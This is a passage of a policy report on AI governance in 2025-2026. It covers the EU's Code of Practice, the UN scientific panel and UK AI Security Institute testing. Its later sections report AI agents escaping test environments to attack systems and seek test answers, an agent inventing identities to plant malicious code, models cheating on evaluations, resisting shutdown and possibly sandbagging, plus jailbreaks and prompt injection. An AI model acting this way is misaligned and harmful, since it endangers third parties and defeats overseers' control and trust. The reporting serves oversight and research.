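Articles 53 and 55 leave many details open. For example, a company's cybersecurity must be "adequate", but the articles don't specify what that requires. The Code of Practice is supposed to provide such details.

Thirteen independent experts, not the Commission, wrote the Code of Practice, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders, civil society organisations and others, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts went through three drafts and missed the planned date of May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that it was adequate for showing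 compliance.

The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter contains a form for recording the documentation the Act requires. The Copyright chapter turns the copyright policy into specific promises, such as that a company's web crawlers will follow a website's instructions not to crawl it. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

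### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The chapter contains ten commitments. For a company with a new model, they amount to the following routine:

1. Write a framework. Soon after notifying the Commission, the company describes how it will assess and control systemic risks. It defines levels of risk in advance, along with the safeguards each level would call for, and gives the AI Office the full text.
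2. Identify the risks. Every signatory must examine four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights.
3. Analyse each risk. The company tests the model, works through scenarios of how harm might come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.
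4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company compares its findings with the levels in its framework and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.
5. Put protections in place. Some limit what users can do with the model, such as filters on its answers or a gradual release. Others are meant to stop outsiders or disloyal employees from stealing the weights.
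6. Report to the AI Office. By the time of release, the company submits a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and it updates the report later as the model or the risks change.
7. Keep watching. After release the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

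The remaining commitments deal with internal matters such as record-keeping and which managers are responsible for which risks.

The fourth step is the weak point because the Code requires each company to decide what risk is acceptable and defend its decision, but sets no common limit. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different limits and both comply with the chapter. The AI Office can question their reasoning if it has staff who understand the tests.

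The third step depends on outside evaluators, a profession that barely exists. The European Commission acknowledges that they are still developing their methods and may reach inconsistent results at first, and it plans to take this into account when enforcing the rules.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Code of Practice had 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies in September 2026. The best-known names are still there, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but none of the well-known Chinese developers is on the list.

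Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. It supported the safety rules but described the copyright provisions as overreach.

Meta refused outright to sign the Code of Practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act.

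### What a signature changes

Signing the Code creates no new legal duties, and a signatory that breaks it has not automatically broken the law. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must explain their own methods, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

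The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith during the first year even if they had not yet implemented all their commitments.

These advantages put some pressure on companies to sign a voluntary document. Christoph thinks the pressure will depend on how visibly the AI Office treats signatories differently from non-signatories. If Meta receives no more questions than Google, other companies will have less reason to sign or to remain signatories.

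A signatory that follows the Code gets less protection than it would from following a harmonised standard, because the Code carries no legal presumption of compliance. Following the Code is only evidence of compliance, and the Commission may find that evidence insufficient.

The Code is a stopgap for standards that are not ready. Under the Act, providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. If the standards organisations take too long or produce unsatisfactory standards, the Commission can adopt technical specifications instead. The Commission can also adopt a formal act making the Code, which 13 outside experts wrote, valid throughout the EU. That would give the Code a much firmer legal status.

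### Too heavy, or too weak?

Industry groups objected to the burden the Code put on providers, which CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called disproportionate. A week before the Code was published, executives from more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act for two years, saying the rules were unclear and too complex. Mistral's chief executive was among them, but Mistral still signed the Code.

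The Commission responds that the duties come from the Act and that the Code makes them easier to meet. This is fair for a company that would otherwise have to invent its own method of compliance, but less convincing for one that already has a method and must now show that it is as good as the Code's. The burden also falls on few companies, since the long Safety and Security chapter does not apply to a start-up whose model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

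The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Before the guidelines were published, industry representatives pointed out that there was no standard way to measure training compute. The Commission responded with counting rules and the 30% margin, which mostly solve that problem. The Commission has no comparable rule for when a risk is acceptable. A numerical threshold might have given companies more certainty, but the experts would have had to set it for models that didn't exist yet, and a mistake would have been hard to correct.

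Civil-society groups, by contrast, worried that the drafters had weakened the Code to please the companies. The third draft moved risks to fundamental rights to a list that companies could consider if they wished. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested. The final text met some of the critics' demands by requiring signatories to look for such risks. But the only risks that signatories must cover for every model are the four in the second step above, which do not include large-scale discrimination.

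Defenders of the Code can reply that the Act still covers fundamental rights and that a voluntary code cannot repeal any of it. They can add that evaluators have better tests for hacking than for discrimination across a whole society. The first point is correct in law but may matter little in practice. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, so the AI Office will probably also give less attention to a risk that the Code treats lightly.

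Critics also objected that a company may submit its model report as late as the day of release, which leaves the AI Office no time to study it before the public starts using the model. The Commission can point out that it learns of a model much earlier, through the notification, and that it encourages companies to talk to the office informally during training. Those talks are voluntary, however, so a company can still wait until release day to share its test results.

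## 2025–2026: the UN scientific panel

The UN Panel grew out of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened in 2023, the year Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI. It concluded that these discussions needed a scientific basis. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a permanent scientific panel and a forum where all countries could discuss AI policy.

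UN member states took up both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They still had to decide how to choose the Panel's members and how much influence governments would have over them.

### Negotiating independence

Negotiators disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the Panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. He writes that those countries wanted governments to be able to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

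The two sides agreed more easily on other threats to the Panel's independence. They wanted to protect it from large technology companies, which fund much AI research. They also wanted to limit UN agencies to administrative support, because those agencies compete with one another for mandates and donations.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States did not request one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the United States did request a vote at the same meeting on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

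### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) instructs the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research in "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". The Panel can therefore report how often a type of safeguard fails, but it isn't supposed to tell governments to require a better one. It may also publish thematic briefs between annual reports, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year.

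The Panel cannot test models, set standards or bind states or companies. If nobody has studied a question, it can only point out the gap.

The Assembly also gave the Panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed money or help in kind.

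Because military AI is excluded, the Panel may cover only part of some subjects. For example, it may assess whether a chatbot could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same chatbot could help an army do so.

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before Guterres recommended 40 to the Assembly, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The resolution required published selection criteria and a balance of regions and sexes. It barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

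The 19 women and 21 men on the Panel come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. Most are AI specialists, but one co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not automatically disqualify someone with a conflict of interest, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

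The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and questioned whether the Panel could resist the industry's influence. The promise about instructions covers an employer who tells a member what to write, but does less about a member who avoids criticising the employer without being told to. But if company scientists were excluded, the Panel would lose some of the people who best understand how frontier models work.

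### The vote of 117 to 2

When the list of panel members came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, by the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

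The American representative called the Panel and the associated forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

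Supporters replied that AI crosses borders. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that no state could build the necessary rules alone. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The complaint about regulation does not apply to the Panel. It applies better to the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, because the resolution requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Such understandings are far from regulation, but international rules often begin with texts like these.

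The complaint about selection is partly fair. The criteria were public, but the Assembly voted on a single list of 40 names, and the resolution did not require Guterres to explain why he chose these candidates over the other 2,560 or so.

Some of the Panel's supporters also had concerns. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The Panel's first report gives the number of meetings but does not explain how members settle disagreements.

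### A report in three months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, it published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July. The UN had announced this as the first annual report, but the Panel called it preliminary and promised a comprehensive one in 2027.

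The report cites 386 sources, including journal articles, preprints, official statistics and an earlier international review, the International AI Safety Report. Some of its evidence comes from companies with an interest in the results. Its case study on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies largely on Anthropic and on Mozilla, which makes Firefox and used the model to look for flaws. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Some of that increase may reflect a greater effort to find bugs.

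The report was produced quickly, and a slower review would probably have caught some inconsistencies. For example, the executive summary states that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the report gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940.

### Capabilities

The Panel finds that AI capabilities are improving quickly, perhaps at an increasing rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. According to one study the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

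The Panel itself explains why these scores are less reliable than they look. A model's training data may have included the answers, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In ordinary use, AI systems remain unreliable at long projects, at getting facts right and in most of the world's 7,000 languages. For example, translation software has mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which up to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

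Production of advanced AI is highly concentrated. American institutions released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most governments therefore depend on models they can neither build nor inspect.

### Risks

Some of the risks in the report have already caused harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The Panel says chatbots that flatter and agree with users have been a factor in several severe mental health incidents, although the evidence for some of the deaths it cites consists of allegations in lawsuits. Attackers have also made widely used coding agents run malicious commands by hiding instructions in material the agents read, succeeding in up to 84% of attempts.

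The evidence on loss of control is more limited. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concludes that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not estimate how likely such outcomes are.

### Safeguards

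The Panel finds that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. This somewhat understates UK AISI's role, since it runs its own tests, but the Panel is right that developers control access to unreleased models.

The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company commitments, and finds that few come with a measure of whether they work. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. If they act now, they may choose the wrong rules, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to intervene.

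Possible improvements include monitoring models after release, reporting incidents and giving trusted evaluators deeper access to closed models. The Panel sometimes does more than list options. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a promising option. Such passages are hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate to be non-prescriptive, and they support the American objection more than the resolution does.

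### Where the evidence conflicts

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It does not identify who disagreed or about what, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular finding or barely more than half did.

The Panel is more open about disagreements between studies. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but a decline among young workers could also disappear in data on workers of all ages.

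Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel accepts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological weapons, but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

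The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

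According to CADE, the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included unequal access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for skills and infrastructure. The Panel's report covers all of these, but that doesn't show it influenced the discussion, because the co-chairs had chosen the Dialogue's themes in advance, including closing the gap between countries, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* shows. CADE's list doesn't include loss of control, the Panel's gravest concern.

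Developing countries also wanted more than a shared assessment. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that represents them, asked for financing and measurable progress.

Two weeks later, McNeil (2026) made a sharper criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argued that the Panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on those companies' money and infrastructure. He also thought that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is a political choice, even under a "non-political" mandate.

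The Panel anticipated part of the first criticism. It warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose control over standards and safeguards, and suggests that groups of countries pool their computing power, data and money. But it also recommends attracting private investment and does not explain how a poor country could do so without becoming dependent on the investor. McNeil's second point is harder to answer, since even a careful review of evidence has to leave some subjects out.

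### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel published an unedited version of its first thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, while world leaders were meeting at the General Assembly.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that permits it. According to Bengio, all three were present in this incident, which happened outside a laboratory.

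The Panel considers two lessons. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and better isolation of the agents would help fix this. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. In that case, stronger barriers would protect only temporarily, because a more capable agent might understand them and plan around them.

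One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, and the Panel had no power to demand OpenAI's internal records. The Panel drew on wider research to support the second lesson and did not predict a severe loss of control. Even so, the press release contains the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw from an incident that ordinary security measures might have prevented.

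### How far the climate comparison holds

The UN Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments and likewise leaves policy decisions to them. The table, based largely on work by the Council on Foreign Relations, shows where the two panels differ.

| | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Governments help to define them | Members choose within the mandate; governments may suggest tasks |
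| Government approval | Governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers | None |
| Authorship | Experts, under a leadership that governments appoint | The 40 members, with drafting support from UN staff |
| Time for an assessment | Six to seven years | One year; three months for the first report |
| Rules of procedure | Set by a meeting of all member states | Not specified in the resolution |

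Governments must approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes it slow, and disputes over climate policy have made it slower. But once a government has approved a summary, it is harder for that government to dismiss the findings later. No government has accepted the UN Panel's findings in this way, and the United States, home to most leading AI developers, voted against appointing the Panel's members.

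In return, the UN Panel can work faster. It could hardly have assessed the Hugging Face incident within the same season under the IPCC's procedures, and an assessment of frontier models that took six years would be useless by the time it was published. But the Panel's work is checked less. Forty people had to cover seven broad fields, from computer science to child safety, which leaves fewer than six members per field if each worked on only one. The thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, although the first brief contained the Panel's most alarming conclusions.

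### Plans for 2027

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, after wider consultation with outside experts. Before then it may issue briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. A brief on governance instruments would address one of the largest gaps in the Preliminary Report.

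The annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue, which will take place in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Governments plan to review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and the General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. It could change or end the Panel's mandate while the first members still have more than a year left to serve.

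## 2025–2026: how the UK AI Security Institute tests models

UK AISI runs its own experiments, whereas the UN Panel has to rely on other people's. AISI often tests models that the public cannot use yet, although it has no legal right to access them.

### Its place in government

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and immediately broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's website still named the old department at the end of November, so official pages disagree about where the institute belongs.

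Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Departures would hurt the institute more than most offices, because its specialists could earn more in the private sector.

The AI Security Institute is well equipped for a government research team, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Some of its leaders used to work for companies whose models it now tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led the governance team at OpenAI. These leaders know how developers work, but they also have to judge their former colleagues.

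### From access to publication

After reaching an agreement with the institute, a developer lets the institute's staff use a model before its release. The staff run most capability tests with many of the usual restrictions removed, to find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those restrictions. When they test the safeguards, they leave the restrictions on and pose as attackers. Some companies also let the institute see how they develop their models.

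The tests still cover most of the subjects in the founding paper of 2023, from hacking to loss of control. The simplest tests are sets of questions or small hacking puzzles that software marks automatically. In longer written tasks, the model might have to write a complete laboratory procedure. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a simulated environment, and has to work out how to reach a goal. In the most realistic studies, the institute gives some human volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compares how well the two groups do. Staff usually repeat each automated task ten times, since a model may solve a problem once and fail the next time.

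The institute sends its results to the developer, which can fix a weakness before releasing the model but may also release it unchanged. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these evaluations with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), findings also reach national security officials and foreign governments.

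The public may learn much less, because the institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks and the government doesn't always say which models it has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

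Because the institute is part of a government department, ministers can make the final decision on what it publishes. Burnham used that authority in November to ask it to release a letter it had written to him. It is less clear how much say a developer has over a report on its own model.

In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September, after OpenAI had released the model, the institute reported that in simulations Astra made supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on.

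### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute published the first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
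| Simplified versions of tasks a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |
| Time an expert needs to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level hacking task for the first time. The task would normally require ten years' experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months.

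According to the report, models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. That percentage is relative to the experts' score. The experts scored 38% on the biology set, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

In another study, people without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a wide plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of one to four, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing a workable plan is also easier than carrying it out.

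The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still calls the increase in the time needed to break a model, from 10 minutes to seven hours, "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is generous, because it compares only two models on one kind of misuse. The report itself includes a model that took five hours to break for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, so better safeguards seem to depend mostly on how much a company spends on them.

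The high scores for self-copying also look less alarming when the stages are combined. To copy itself, a model must get hold of its weights (best score 80%), obtain computing power (84%), install itself (46%) and remain installed (70%). A model that matched all four scores would complete the sequence about 22% of the time if the stages were independent. The exercises were also simplified, and nobody was trying to stop the model.

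The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing this. The result is only partly reassuring, because the search relied largely on the reasoning that models write down, and a model might sandbag without writing about it.

Readers can't use the report to choose a supplier, because the charts hide model and company names. The institute also warns that the results are not a forecast and that it may be underestimating what models can do. Its staff once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, and the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points, an effort that a determined attacker could also make.

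### The simulated attacks of 2026

The report's findings on hacking were out of date within months. In December 2025, models could often complete the easiest stage of a simulated attack on a computer network but rarely the harder ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of such an attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version did so in six of ten.

The improvement from three to six is only weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much by luck nearly one time in five. It matters more that a model finished the attack at all. The AI Security Institute says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations. The institute reported in May that task lengths were doubling faster than before.

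The institute runs these exercises on cyber ranges, simulated networks like Zero Energy. A model starts with limited access and has to complete a long series of steps, each dependent on the ones before. Unlike separate puzzles, a completed range shows that the model can keep track of its progress, recover from a mistake and carry a plan through to the end, at least on that network.

On a test range without defenders, a model can make conspicuous mistakes and try again, whereas a real company has staff who watch for intruders and cut them off. The range's builders also make sure there is a way through, which a well-maintained network may not have. Even so, a success rate of three in ten would be enough for a criminal who can attack a hundred companies.

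A poor score can also be misleading. The institute found in 2026 that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low limit makes a model look weaker than it is.

A good score can overstate a model's ability if the model cheated. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to Mondaq, the institute counts it as cheating when a model goes beyond the task or breaks rules it has been given. Finding the answer key shows that a model will look for one, but doesn't show that it can break into the network.

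The institute also measured how far models with published weights trail closed ones. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Within a year of a closed model's release, anyone may therefore be able to download a model that can do the same things on the range, without the safeguards that the closed model's developer controls.

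### Agents outside their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which was the subject of the UN Panel's first brief. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in the test system to reach the internet, then attacked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the solutions to their test.

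Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of anything. On 6 August Meta disclosed a similar case, in which an outside firm's configuration error had let a Meta model exploit a weakness in another company's service.

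UK AISI also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, when it ran 122 tests with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of the tests, about 8%, the agents took unauthorised actions. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. It invented online identities and used them to try to persuade one of the program's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm to anyone. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and that the institute had never seen such clear autonomy and deception without prompting.

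The set-up partly determines how worrying this is. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most they could do. An ordinary customer's assistant works under tighter limits. But nobody had told the agent to deceive a stranger, and some companies will also give agents internet access and broad permissions.

The institute had good reason to expect trouble before the July incident. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. The institute tightened its security after the incident, but acknowledged on 1 October that some of this work was unfinished. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had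 behaved as it did.

In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee also asked Narayan for an update on the OpenAI incident. Three days later, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had been trying since July to meet the institute, which had finally offered a date when the committee's members were away.

### The White House request

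In September the institute's access came into doubt because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* said the same policy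 applied to "every new frontier model". If so, the institute may have received GPT-6 Astra only after an American review.

Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he spoke of having worked to "retain" access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had resumed. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is hard to tell how much the institute missed. Narayan was franker about the future, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

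### Should testing be compulsory?

Ministers had defended the voluntary system mainly by pointing to its results. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute their main frontier models before release, though he did not rule out legislation. The government also prefers to let existing regulators deal with AI where people use it rather than write one set of rules for every model.

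This argument has some merit, because a company that cooperates willingly may show the institute how it builds its models, whereas one that is compelled may hand over only what the law requires. But Narayan's July list of companies, as eWeek reports it, did not include xAI or Meta, the other two companies the MP had asked about in January. The September dispute weakened his case further by showing that a foreign government could interrupt the arrangement with a request.

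That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban the development of superintelligence.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed case for a statutory duty. The committee praises the institute's research but points out that goodwill does not guarantee access to models, news of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about a risk. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release.

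The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the regulator's proposed powers, which are to require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. The institute's scientists could then keep working with developers without having to punish them, though a company might still become more guarded if the scientists' findings could lead to a ban.

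It is less clear whether a British law could secure access to American models. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. A company whose own government told it to withhold a model might also simply delay releasing it in Britain.

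The law would also have to define what the developer must submit. The July incidents involved agents with tools and internet access, so a test of the underlying model alone could have missed the danger. Mandatory testing would need strict containment rules, because several of these incidents happened during safety tests.

### The position in December 2026

The government moved towards legislation in the autumn, but not towards compulsory testing. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in his October speech. He proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation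 on developers, and that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident.

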